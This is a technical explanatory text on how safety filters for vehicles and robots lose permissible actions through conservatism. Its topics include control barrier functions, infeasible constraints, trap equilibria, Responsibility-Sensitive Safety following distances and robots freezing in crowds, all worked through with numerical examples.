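An engineer might require the vehicle to stay at least two seconds of travel away from the wall, so that d ≥ 2v, where d is the distance and v the speed. Up to 12 m/s this rule defines a safe set, because the vehicle can always brake hard enough to keep to it. But at 3 m/s it requires 6 m, when 0.75 m would be enough. A vehicle moving at 12 m/s, 24 m from the wall, is exactly on the boundary of the set. The distance is shrinking by 12 m per second, and each 1 m/s² of braking reduces the required distance by only 2 m per second, so full braking is the only action that keeps to the rule. In the same state, the maximal safe set allows everything from full braking to full acceleration, so the restriction comes entirely from the rule's conservatism.

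A vehicle approaching a wall doesn't need the two-second rule, because one line of algebra gives the exact answer. For systems with many state variables, engineers often have no better option than such a rule. *Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020) notes that algorithms for computing explicit safe sets are slow and handle such systems only by returning small, conservative sets. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds that smooth approximations of a safe set lose some of it wherever several limits meet. For example, an ellipse inside a rectangle covers at most 79% of it, and with six state variables, an ellipsoid covers at most 8% of the corresponding box.

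### Margins for disturbance

As before, if the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the distance required to stop from 12 m/s rises from 12 m to 18 m. The vehicle at 24 m keeps all its actions for now, but it has to start braking half a second earlier. Braking earlier is merely conservative if the brakes can't be that weak. If they can, it is unavoidable, because a filter that assumed 6 m/s² and waited until 12 m would let the vehicle hit the wall at almost 7 m/s.

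Gurriet tested such a margin on a Segway with a third wheel added for balance. The filter had to keep it within 3 m of its starting point and below 3 m/s while the controller constantly requested full motor current in one direction. With a safe set computed for a mass of 70 to 75 kg, the filter kept the empty vehicle, which weighed about 73 kg, within bounds. With a 57 kg weight on board, the vehicle left the safe set. In Gurriet's model, stopping distance is proportional to mass, so the weight increased that distance by almost 80%. A safe set computed for 70 to 130 kg worked with and without the weight.

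The wider assumption probably had little effect on the empty Segway's performance. Gurriet ran it inside the wider safe set with two filters, one assuming a mass of at most 75 kg and the other at most 135 kg, and found minimal difference in performance. But both filters used the same safe set, so the comparison does not show how much shrinking that set limited the vehicle.

Some filters plan a short trajectory at every cycle. Hsu and colleagues describe how such a filter adds margins by enlarging the failure set, shrinking the set in which the plan must end, and reserving part of the action range to correct deviations. If the vehicle planned to brake at 5 m/s² and kept 1 m/s² in reserve, it would need 14.4 m to stop instead of 12 m, before any margin for position error.

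Margins grow much larger when the disturbance includes other people's movements, and a filter designed to handle everything pedestrians might do can leave a robot unable to move through a crowd.

### Weak fallback policies

Now suppose the brakes are known to deliver 6 m/s², but the filter's fallback policy is to brake gently, at 2 m/s². Gentle braking from 12 m/s takes 36 m and the wall is 24 m away, so the filter rejects the present state, even though the vehicle could stop in 12 m. All of this loss is conservatism, because the fallback uses only a third of the available braking.

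A filter that had been running all along would have stepped in at 36 m, so the vehicle would never have reached this state. But the sensors might first detect the wall at 24 m. The monitor would then reject every action, including full braking, because no action could bring the vehicle within one cycle to a state from which gentle braking would stop it in time. If the filter responds by applying its fallback, gentle braking, the vehicle hits the wall at 6.9 m/s. Full braking would have stopped it 12 m short of the wall, and after 0.6 s would have brought it back to a state from which gentle braking was enough.

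The filter can also reject safe actions because it doesn't simulate far enough ahead. If it simulates full braking for only 1.5 s, a vehicle that starts at 12 m/s is still moving at 3 m/s when the simulation ends. The simulation has not shown that the vehicle can stop, so the filter rejects the action even if the wall is a kilometre away.

### Limits on how fast the system may approach the boundary

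A filter can lose actions even if it uses the maximal safe set, exact brake figures and full braking as its fallback. Filters based on control barrier functions do this deliberately. Such a function h, as described earlier, is non-negative on a safe set. It must also be smooth and negative everywhere else, and every state in the set must have at least one available action for which

> dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

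where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ that the engineer chooses. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition stops it from decreasing any further. Inside the set, h may decrease, but by no more than a fraction γ of its current value per second.

The filter then looks for the action u closest to the one the controller requested:

> minimise ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the limits on u.

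For many machines, dh/dt is a linear function of the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle these quickly, but the filter needs an answer within every control cycle.

For the vehicle, h = d − v²/12 describes the maximal safe set. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the speed v changes at rate a, the acceleration, so

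> dh/dt = −v − va/6 = −v(1 + a/6).

The barrier condition becomes v(1 + a/6) ≤ γh, or a ≤ 6γh/v − 6. At a speed of 12 m/s and a distance of 24 m, h is 12 and h/v is 1, so the condition is a ≤ 6γ − 6.

| γ (per second) | Accelerations allowed at 12 m/s and 24 m | Distance below which the vehicle may not hold 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6 to −3 m/s² | 36 m |
| 1 | −6 to 0 m/s² | 24 m |
| 1.5 | −6 to +3 m/s² | 20 m |
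| 5 | −6 to +3 m/s² | 14.4 m |

If the controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter with γ = 0.5 makes the vehicle brake at 3 m/s², the one with γ = 1 makes it hold its speed, and the other two leave the request unchanged. The filter allows the whole range in this state when γ is 1.5 or higher.

The safe set is the same in every row, so it doesn't show that the barrier filter with γ = 0.5 starts slowing a vehicle travelling at 12 m/s 21.6 m earlier than the one with γ = 5. The γ = 0.5 filter and the gentle-fallback filter both start to intervene at 36 m. At this speed, the gentle-fallback filter rejects every closer state, while the γ = 0.5 filter accepts a vehicle only 12.5 m from the wall as long as it brakes almost fully.

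Relative to the maximal safe set, everything a small γ forbids is conservatism. At 24 m the vehicle could hold its speed for another second before it had to brake fully. But intervening early leaves time to absorb delays. If the vehicle holds its speed, the filter first intervenes 1/γ seconds before the last moment for full braking, which is 2 seconds at γ = 0.5 and 0.2 seconds at γ = 5. A brake delay of 0.2 seconds would use up the entire margin at γ = 5. Borquez and colleagues also point out that a filter which waits until the boundary and then switches to its fallback makes the system jitter. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off, calling a large γ less restrictive but more myopic.

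Hsu and colleagues prove the safety guarantee for γ smaller than one divided by the length of the control cycle, or 10 per second for a cycle of 0.1 s. As γ approaches 10 per second, the distance at which the vehicle must start slowing from 12 m/s approaches 13.2 m. This is also the limit for a perfect filter with that cycle, so raising γ can bring a barrier filter arbitrarily close to perfect, but the vehicle then brakes late and abruptly.

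### Constraints that leave no action

The motorway rules in the previous section counted braking harder than 2 m/s² as abrupt. Suppose the engineer adds "never brake abruptly" to the barrier filter with γ = 0.5. In the present state, the barrier requires braking of at least 3 m/s² and the new rule allows at most 2 m/s², so the vehicle has no permissible action, even though each rule is reasonable on its own.

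Raising γ to 1.5 only delays the problem. The vehicle may now do anything from braking at 2 m/s² to full acceleration, but even if it brakes at 2 m/s² immediately, after about a second it is 12.6 m from the wall at 9.9 m/s. The barrier then requires more than 2 m/s², and the permissible set is empty again. With both rules in force, the vehicle needs 36 m to stop from 12 m/s, so at 24 m it was already too late to satisfy both. The engineer has to compute the safe set for all the rules together, because safe sets computed for each rule separately can overlap in states from which the vehicle will eventually have to break a rule.

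Whether the lost actions were safe depends on why the second rule exists. If braking harder than 2 m/s² would throw standing passengers to the floor, both rules are hard requirements and the vehicle needs 36 m. If the rule is about comfort, treating it as a hard requirement is conservative because it excludes safe actions.

A single badly chosen rule can have the same effect. At 15 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the vehicle just satisfies the two-second rule, but it would have to brake at 7.5 m/s² to keep satisfying it. A filter that enforces the rule would leave no permissible action, although the vehicle could stop in less than 19 m.

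When a system has several barriers and several possible actions, such as braking and steering, each barrier excludes part of the range of actions, and together they may exclude all of it. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which the quadratic program still has a solution. These conditions are sufficient, so a filter that doesn't meet them may still have a permissible action.

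The usual remedy is to let the filter break one of the rules, by adding a variable to the program for the size of the violation and a term that penalises it. For the vehicle with γ = 0.5, the filter would then brake at 3 m/s², exceeding the comfort limit by 1 m/s². Softening a comfort limit is sensible, but the softened rule is no longer guaranteed to hold.

### Systems that stop short of the goal

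Many filters instead soften the requirement that the system keep making progress towards its goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a robot can then stop permanently at a safe point that is not the goal. Even in their simplest example, which had one round obstacle, a robot that could move in any direction and started well away from the obstacle never reached the goal.

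In a simplified version of their example, the goal is at the origin and an obstacle with a radius of 1.5 m is centred 3 m north of it. For each metre of error, the controller requests a correction of 6 m/s east–west or 1 m/s north–south. A robot coming from the north reaches the obstacle's northernmost point, 4.5 m from the goal, where the controller requests 4.5 m/s due south. The filter removes any motion into the obstacle, which here is all of the requested motion, so the robot stops.

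A small push does not free the robot. If it moves 15 cm east, the curve of the obstacle turns the southward command into an eastward slide at about 0.45 m/s. But the controller also pulls it west at 0.9 m/s, so it returns to the top and stays there, even though there is free space on both sides. If the controller corrected both errors equally strongly, the westward pull would be only 0.15 m/s and the robot would slide round the obstacle. Reis and colleagues show that the robot gets trapped if, at the point where it stops, the obstacle curves less sharply than the contour lines of the function the controller is designed to reduce.

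Adjusting γ does not free the robot. While the robot stands still, h is constant, so dh/dt = 0. If the filter is holding it there, the barrier condition is at its limit, so 0 = −γh and h must be zero. The robot is therefore on the boundary of the safe set whatever the value of γ. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that when a filter corrects a controller that would reach the goal from anywhere on its own, the points where the system can get stuck depend neither on α nor on which barrier function describes the safe set.

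They also show that, leaving aside degenerate cases, a system with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle has an odd number of these points, and therefore at least one. Of k such points, (k + 1)/2 are saddle points, which hold the system only if it arrives along an exact path, and the rest are traps that attract everything nearby. The robot with equal corrections has one saddle point, at the top of the obstacle. The robot with unequal corrections has a trap at the top and a saddle point on either side of it. For one nonconvex obstacle, Mestres and colleagues show that every controller of the kind they study leaves a trap.

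The robot stops in these cases because the filter picks the permissible action closest to the one requested, and that action is to stand still. Other permissible actions would take the robot around the obstacle. Conservatism isn't the cause, because at the boundary the filter blocks only motion into the obstacle, which a perfect filter would also block. Allowing more actions therefore doesn't help. Preventing the stops requires changing the controller or the rule for choosing among permissible actions.

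Reis and colleagues add a third constraint to the program and let it rotate the controller's function, so that the pull towards the goal never lines up with the direction out of the obstacle. In their simulations, every robot then reached the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that the extra constraint might leave the program without a solution, which Reis and colleagues rule out only by assumption. They also show that when one program handles both safety and progress, the system can get stuck in the interior of the safe set. Tan and Dimarogonas's modification needs no new assumptions and removes all the interior points where the system gets stuck, but only one type of such point on the boundary. A planner that chooses a route round the obstacle before the filter has to act avoids the problem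 in simple cases, but the filter's safety then no longer ensures that the combined system does its job.

### Variables the barrier leaves out

A filter can also cause trouble in a part of the system that the requirement does not cover. Choi and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole balanced on it, using a filter to keep the pole within 60° of upright. The pole stayed within that limit, but the cart kept drifting further away. The failure set did not include the end of the track, which a real cart would soon have reached.

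In the simplest example, the system has three state variables. The filter has to keep the first from becoming negative, and the third grows unless the controller holds it back. Without a filter, the controller brought the system to its target and never let the first variable become negative. The barrier filter intervened anyway, because it limits how fast the first variable may fall as it approaches zero, and the controller exceeded that limit. The intervention caused the third variable to grow without bound, so the controller failed.

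Choi and colleagues derive conditions for avoiding this, which they call minimum-phase conditions after a similar idea in older control theory. Roughly, the variables that the barrier leaves out must settle while the barrier condition holds, either on their own or because the controller can steer them without violating that condition. For linear systems with a single action, they must settle on their own. If they do not, Choi and colleagues conclude that the designer must not use such a filter.

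Here a more permissive filter can be more stable. Choi and colleagues gave the cart a controller designed to satisfy the conditions. With γ = 2 the cart still drifted because the filter reacted too slowly, but with γ = 10 it stayed within bounds. In another version, they added a motor that could turn the pole directly. A filter that enforced both the pole's limit and a condition on the cart's motion then kept the cart and pole under control. Their analysis assumes that actuators can deliver any force, which real motors can't, so a real cart may not be able to achieve everything the conditions imply.

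Mestres and colleagues find similar problems in other systems. For any linear system with fewer actions than state variables, there is a safe set for which every controller that keeps the system inside it lets the state grow without limit from some starting points. With three state variables, a filter can also make the system circle an obstacle forever, whatever the value of γ.

### The price of getting actions back

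Raising γ requires no extra computation, but it makes motion less smooth and reduces the margin for delays. It is also hard to do well without an existing barrier function. Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch build one from any available convex safe set. They measure how far the set would have to shrink towards its centre before the state lay on its boundary. If the set could shrink to 60% of its size, the barrier function's value, h, is 0.4. A parameter s between 0 and 1 sets the largest fraction of h that the system may lose in one cycle. With s = 0.1, h must be at least 0.36 after the next cycle, and with s = 1 it only has to stay non-negative.

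Their filter can also guide a system that has left the safe set back into it, which the filter with the gentle fallback could not do. To do this, it needs a second, larger set in which the system can withstand an assumed disturbance. The method works for linear systems with convex constraints, such as the electric motor drive they tested it on, but most robots moving among obstacles are not in this class.

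A stronger fallback reduces the required distance from 36 m to 12 m, but the guarantee then holds only if the brakes deliver 6 m/s² every time. For more complicated machines, engineers can train a neural network as the fallback and check it by simulation while the machine runs. According to Hsu and colleagues, this check makes the filter somewhat more conservative again, because it has to cover every state that the disturbances could produce.

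A filter that simulates its fallback during operation can use a large safe set without computing it. But to be certain the predicted path is safe, it would have to check the path at every instant. Gurriet has the filter check a finite number of instants and add a margin for what might happen between them. At 12 m/s, with a check every 0.1 s along the predicted path, a margin of 0.6 m is enough, because the vehicle is never more than 0.05 s from the nearest check. Halving the interval halves the margin but doubles the number of constraints in the program.

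The remaining option is to approximate the maximal safe set more closely. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks to do this for systems with up to 13 state variables. The networks learn only a correction, which the filter subtracts from the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle. For the vehicle and the wall, the correction would be v²/12. Because the correction is never negative, the learned safe set cannot include a state where the robot touches a detected obstacle, however inaccurate the network is. In simulations and tests on ground and flying robots, this method avoided collisions better than filters based on distance alone or on hand-designed barriers.

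But the learned set can include states from which a collision is inevitable. If a network learned v²/14 instead of v²/12, the filter would accept a vehicle moving at 12 m/s when it is 10.3 m from the wall, and even full braking would not stop it in time.

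## Worst-case assumptions: long following distances and robots that freeze

On a road or in a crowded room, disturbances include whatever other people do next, and the more of these possibilities a filter guards against, the fewer actions it leaves available. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the extreme example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars. Any of them could steer into it, whatever it does, so a specification that required safety even in this case would prevent the car from driving at all.

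### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, replace the requirement that a car never be in a collision with the requirement that it never cause one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns tort law's duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others, into formulas. The model has five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

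The rules also had to leave the car useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a careful but useless rule that lets a car change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust. In dense traffic, that car would hold everyone up. RSS instead relies on other drivers to react reasonably, and defines in numbers what counts as reasonable. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the vehicle.

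### Deriving the minimum following distance

The first rule, not to hit the car in front, becomes a minimum distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. The follower takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating when the braking begins. It then brakes at a rate that it can guarantee. The follower's speed is v_r, the lead car's speed is v_f, the response time is ρ, the follower's maximum acceleration is a, its guaranteed braking is b_min, and the hardest braking assumed for the lead car is b_max. The minimum distance is

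> d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance that the follower covers before it starts to brake. By then its speed has risen to v_r + aρ, and the third term is its stopping distance from that speed. The last term is the lead car's stopping distance. It counts in the follower's favour, because the lead car moves forward by that much before it stops.

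Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The follower has a response time of 0.5 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower accelerates to 31 m/s and covers 15.25 m before it brakes. If it can guarantee braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 120.1 m to stop. The lead car needs 56.25 m, so the minimum distance between them is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 m.

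| Follower's guaranteed braking | Minimum distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour | Minimum distance if the lead car could stop instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s | 1,280 | 135 m |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s | 2,450 | 95 m |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 s | 4,490 | 75 m |

The fourth column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum distance. At 30 m/s, 108,000 m of traffic passes a fixed point each hour, and each car takes up its own length plus the gap in front of it.

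The guaranteed braking matters so much because it determines the largest term. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and gives 4 m/s² as an example. With that value and his example response time of 0.3 s, the distance is 70 m. To follow more closely, the car must be ready to brake harder than its passengers would like. A faster response also shortens the distance, which is one reason slow computation is a problem.

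The distance defines a safe set, and braking is the fallback policy. While the gap is long enough, the follower may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. When the gap becomes too short, the follower must start braking within the response time, at b_min or harder, until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped. The formula allows for both the delay and the braking, so the cars do not touch. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the proof with a theorem prover. They also generated monitors that compare the cars' motion with the model during operation, because the proof no longer applies once a real car does something the model excludes.

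With several cars nearby, the software can compute a maximum acceleration for each and obey the lowest. These limits cannot conflict, so the car always has a permissible action, which is not true of every combination of barriers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a designer could easily lose this property by also requiring the car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

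### Whether the rule slows traffic

In *Vision Zero* (2018), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that RSS can prevent nearly all crashes without reducing traffic flow. They propose adding it to human-driven cars, where it would brake gently and early when the driver gets too close to the car in front. Existing emergency braking waits until a crash is a second or two away. Cars with emergency braking and collision warnings have 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries, and *Vision Zero* estimates that the proposed system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare it with lowering the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens everyone's journey by about two thirds, whereas their system would slow only drivers who follow too closely.

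That is a good argument against lower speed limits, but the flow in a lane also depends on the gaps between cars. US highway engineers put the maximum for human drivers at about 2,400 cars per lane per hour, at about 85 km/h. With the parameters used above, RSS at that speed would allow about 1,470, 2,600 or 4,240 cars an hour, depending on whether the following car is sure to brake at a rate of at least 4, 6 or 8 m/s². The claim therefore holds only if cars are ready to brake harder than is comfortable. With 4 m/s², the flow peaks at about 1,890 cars an hour, at a speed of about 33 km/h.

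The gentle braking in *Vision Zero* has the same difficulty. Its formula lets the braking build up gradually. If it builds up to 4 m/s² over one second, the formula requires 71 m between two cars at 30 m/s. Many drivers keep only 40 m on a busy motorway, and the system would brake whenever they did. If the braking builds up to 8 m/s² in the same time, 15 m is enough and the system would not brake at 40 m, but a stop would no longer be gentle.

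Simulations of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) have to vary its parameters, as Mattas and colleagues did in 2019 when they compared it with human driving on a simulated freeway. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, by Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, calls the original RSS following distance overly conservative and tests a modified version on car-following scenarios recorded in Shanghai. A companion study, *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021), used 6,146 such scenarios, of which 223 were safety-critical. Including safety-critical scenarios makes this a better test than ordinary traffic alone, in which a rule that is too lax would rarely cause a crash.

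Among other changes, Hassanin and colleagues revised the assumption of maximum acceleration during the response time. Dropping this assumption altogether would shorten the 79 m following distance in the example by only 8 m, to 71 m, whereas raising the guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² would shorten it by 40 m.

*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) proves that cars can also follow more closely at high speed if their fallback includes swerving as well as braking. At low speed they can use the RSS distance. However, a swerve needs free space to the side, which is often missing in dense traffic, where a shorter gap would help most.

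### Why the true worst case is unusable

All of these distances depend on the braking values chosen. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens if those values have to cover everything that can occur on a road. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, but the findings are unfavorable to RSS.

The follower cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, because that depends on its tyres, any upgrades to its brakes and even the strength of its driver's leg. Most cars cannot brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some tyres grip better, so a proof cannot use this figure as a limit. The follower's own braking ability is uncertain too. Its brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle, and it has less grip available for stopping when it is going downhill or round a bend. Road conditions can also differ between the two cars. On a snowy road,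 the lead car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s. If the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at no more than 1 g, 40.5 m is enough. If the follower might be on ice and brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 m. If the lead car might also brake harder than 1 g, the distance is 727 m, which assumes in effect that the lead car stops instantly. With 5 m cars, a lane carries about 1,980 cars an hour at 40.5 m and about 120 at 727 m. An engineer who used a single worst case for all weather would require 727 m even on a dry summer day.

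Even that would not cover every case. In another example from Koopman and colleagues, a car follows another at a great distance into a steep, icy valley. The lead car slides down and partway up the far side. The follower slides to the bottom, and the lead car slides back into it. No following distance calculated on the assumption that the lead car only moves forward would prevent this. The lead car could also hit a fallen boulder and stop almost at once, or swerve and reveal a slower car just ahead.

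Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses. It compares the positions where the two cars stop, but a follower with better brakes can hit the lead car while both are still moving. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the lead car starts to brake at 4 m/s². The follower speeds up for half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a negative number, and so a minimum distance of zero. But when the follower starts to brake, it is travelling at 31 m/s and the lead car at 28 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 0.75 m. The gap shrinks by another 1.1 m before their speeds are equal, so the follower needs an initial gap of about 1.9 m.

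The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the lead car, an assumption Hasuo marks as crucial. The formula is wrong only when an engineer applies it where the assumption doesn't hold. This is an easy mistake to make when the software adjusts both braking values to the conditions. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case and use whichever gives the longer distance.

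### Splitting the operating conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, flat motorways at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover icy hills. Each region has strict limits on braking and other parameters, so an engineer can calculate the worst case for that region alone and prove the car safe within it. During operation, the software estimates which region the car is in and applies that region's rules.

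This recovers most of the lost permissiveness. The car follows at 40.5 m on a dry road and at several hundred metres only on ice. Engineers can concentrate on common conditions and let the car be very cautious in rare ones. They can also test each region by physically making the car stop under the worst conditions the region allows.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves uncertainty about whether the car has chosen the right region. Suppose a car at 25 m/s keeps a 40.5 m gap because its software has classified the road as dry, but on a freezing bridge its brakes deliver only 0.3 g. If the car in front brakes at 1 g, the follower needs a 100 m gap and hits it at about 67 km/h. The proof for the dry region is still correct but does not apply on the bridge. Koopman and colleagues therefore want the software to consider likely conditions as well as measured ones, and to slow down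 before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it has detected no ice.

This split is sensible, since the distance within a region can be calculated from physics, while deciding which region applies takes evidence. But the overall probability of a crash now depends on a classifier that has not been proved correct. The regions also help only if the car can tell them apart. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car might test its brakes from time to time, and note that much more work is needed on how to balance the benefits of such tests against their drawbacks.

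### The distances that drivers keep

People do not leave enough room for the worst case either. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) measured following distances in recordings that the driverless-car company Waymo had published from six US cities. The study projected each vehicle's path three seconds ahead in a straight line and checked whether it met another vehicle travelling in a similar direction. If it did, the driver's score was the share of the three-second distance that was free. A driver who would cover 40 m in three seconds but has only 30 m of free road scores 0.75.

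Bogdoll and colleagues found a mean score of 0.867 across 14,317,443 data points, each the average for one driver in one scenario. Just over half of the drivers kept the full three seconds. Almost 80% scored at least 0.75, which corresponds to 2.25 seconds, and very few scored below 0.4. However, a driver with nobody ahead gets a perfect score, so the share keeping three seconds overstates how many people deliberately keep their distance. The averages can also hide short periods of close following.

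The three-second rule is stricter than RSS with most parameter settings. At 15 m/s, a typical speed in town, the worked example's parameters require time gaps of 1.7, 1.0 or 0.6 seconds. Most of the recorded drivers left longer gaps on average, which gives the developers of RSS some support for urban streets. The recordings provide little evidence about motorways or merging, where Maierhofer, Esterle and their colleagues found many gaps shorter than their rules allow.

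If a car keeps a longer gap than the drivers around it, others will also move into that gap. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s on the motorway, 79 m behind the car in front, and another car moves in 50 m ahead at the same speed. With guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², the first car has to brake at that rate for about 0.9 seconds after its response time, and loses about 13 km/h. In dense traffic this could happen every few minutes, and each time the drivers behind would have to brake too.

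### Robots that freeze

Pedestrians can stop or turn much faster than cars, and they have no lanes. If a robot's filter allows for every movement a pedestrian could make, the space it has to avoid grows quickly. A person who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 1.5 m after one second, an area of 7 m². After two seconds the area is 28 m², and after four it is 113 m². With a few people nearby, these areas soon cover the whole floor.

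Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a usable path often exists. The same thing happens if the robot predicts people's probable positions instead of all their possible ones. A simple method assumes that each person keeps walking at the same velocity, with an error that accumulates over time. The region where each person is likely to be therefore grows with every prediction step, until the regions overlap and leave no gap.

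A robot that stops can be in the way, as a stalled robotaxi is when it blocks a street. The evasive paths a robot may choose instead can be dangerous, as Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

Trautman and Krause argue that individual prediction and its uncertainty have little to do with why robots freeze, although several research groups had tried to solve the problem with more accurate models of how individuals walk. Suppose that two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor, and the robot can predict exactly where they would walk if it were not there. The gap between them and the gaps beside the walls are all narrower than the robot, so a planner that treats these paths as fixed finds no way through. But the two people would see the robot coming and move apart. The planner fails because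 it leaves out their reaction, and more precise predictions of the same paths would not help.

This argument shows that perfect individual predictions are not enough in some crowds, but it does not show that uncertainty is unimportant. In one of Trautman's own diagrams, reducing uncertainty frees the robot in a sparse crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing to both the spread of predictions and the lack of a model of cooperation. This seems the better account, because spreading predictions can stop a robot among a few people who are far apart, while a robot that does not model cooperation stops in a dense crowd however well it predicts.

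### Testing whether people make room

Trautman and Krause built a planner that predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate probability distribution for each path, based on where the person or robot has been and is heading. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair and every moment,

> 1 − α exp(−distance/(2h²)),

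where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the planner discourages closeness, and h sets the range. With α = 0.9, 2h² = 0.5 and distance in metres, the factor is 0.1 when two of them are in the same place and 0.88 when they are a metre apart. Combinations in which people and the robot make room for each other therefore become more probable. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path in it, then observes and plans again. A later version also allows for several possible destinations, which it learns from where people tend to linger.

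In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested both versions in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m through lunchtime crowds in an area of 20 m², usually with between five and thirty people present. They had no instructions, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot and the filming. Three overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, to imitate the limits of onboard sensors.

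The researchers compared the two cooperative planners with a person steering the robot by remote control, a widely used method that reacts to nearby obstacles, and a non-cooperative planner that predicted people's movements. Over about three months, they completed 488 of roughly 800 attempted runs. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner with several destinations performed about as well as the human operators. The non-cooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version and more than twice as often as the simpler cooperative one. The reactive method failed in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

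These results support the diagnosis, since planners that expected people to make room did better among real people, who were free not to make room. But the researchers had made the robot conspicuous, giving it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, because diners in a crowd could hardly see the first design. An operator had to stay within a few metres to stop it in an emergency, and Trautman and colleagues say this probably influenced the crowd. They tried to keep conditions the same for every planner, so the comparison between planners is more reliable than the absolute performance. The study also took place in one cafeteria at a technical university, so it doesn't establish how people would treat a robot in a railway station, or a robot that is heavier or faster.

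Another remedy, *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), depends less on cooperation. It predicts where pedestrians are about to form an area in which the robot would get stuck or be in people's way, and steers the robot round that area in advance. Combined with a learned collision-avoidance method, it reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios compared with earlier methods. It doesn't help when there is no way round, as when two people side by side block a corridor. Both sets of experiments are several years old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current robots, but the corridor example applies to any planner that treats people's paths as fixed.

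The cooperative planner assigns close encounters a low probability but does not forbid them, so it is not a safety filter. The robot follows the most probable combination of paths for itself and the people around it, even though those people may move differently. An engineer could add a safety filter after the planner, but if that filter guarded against every possible human movement, the robot would freeze again.

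### Assuming anything possible or anything reasonable

A filter can guard against every physically possible movement by others, or only against movements its designers consider reasonable. If two cars meet head-on in a single lane and the oncoming driver may do anything possible, no distance is safe, because that driver can still hit a car that has stopped. RSS instead assumes that both cars brake after a response time, and that the one on the wrong side brakes harder. With both cars travelling at 15 m/s, the response time and acceleration from the motorway example, and braking of 6 m/s² for the car on the wrong side and 4 m/s² for the other, 69 m is enough.

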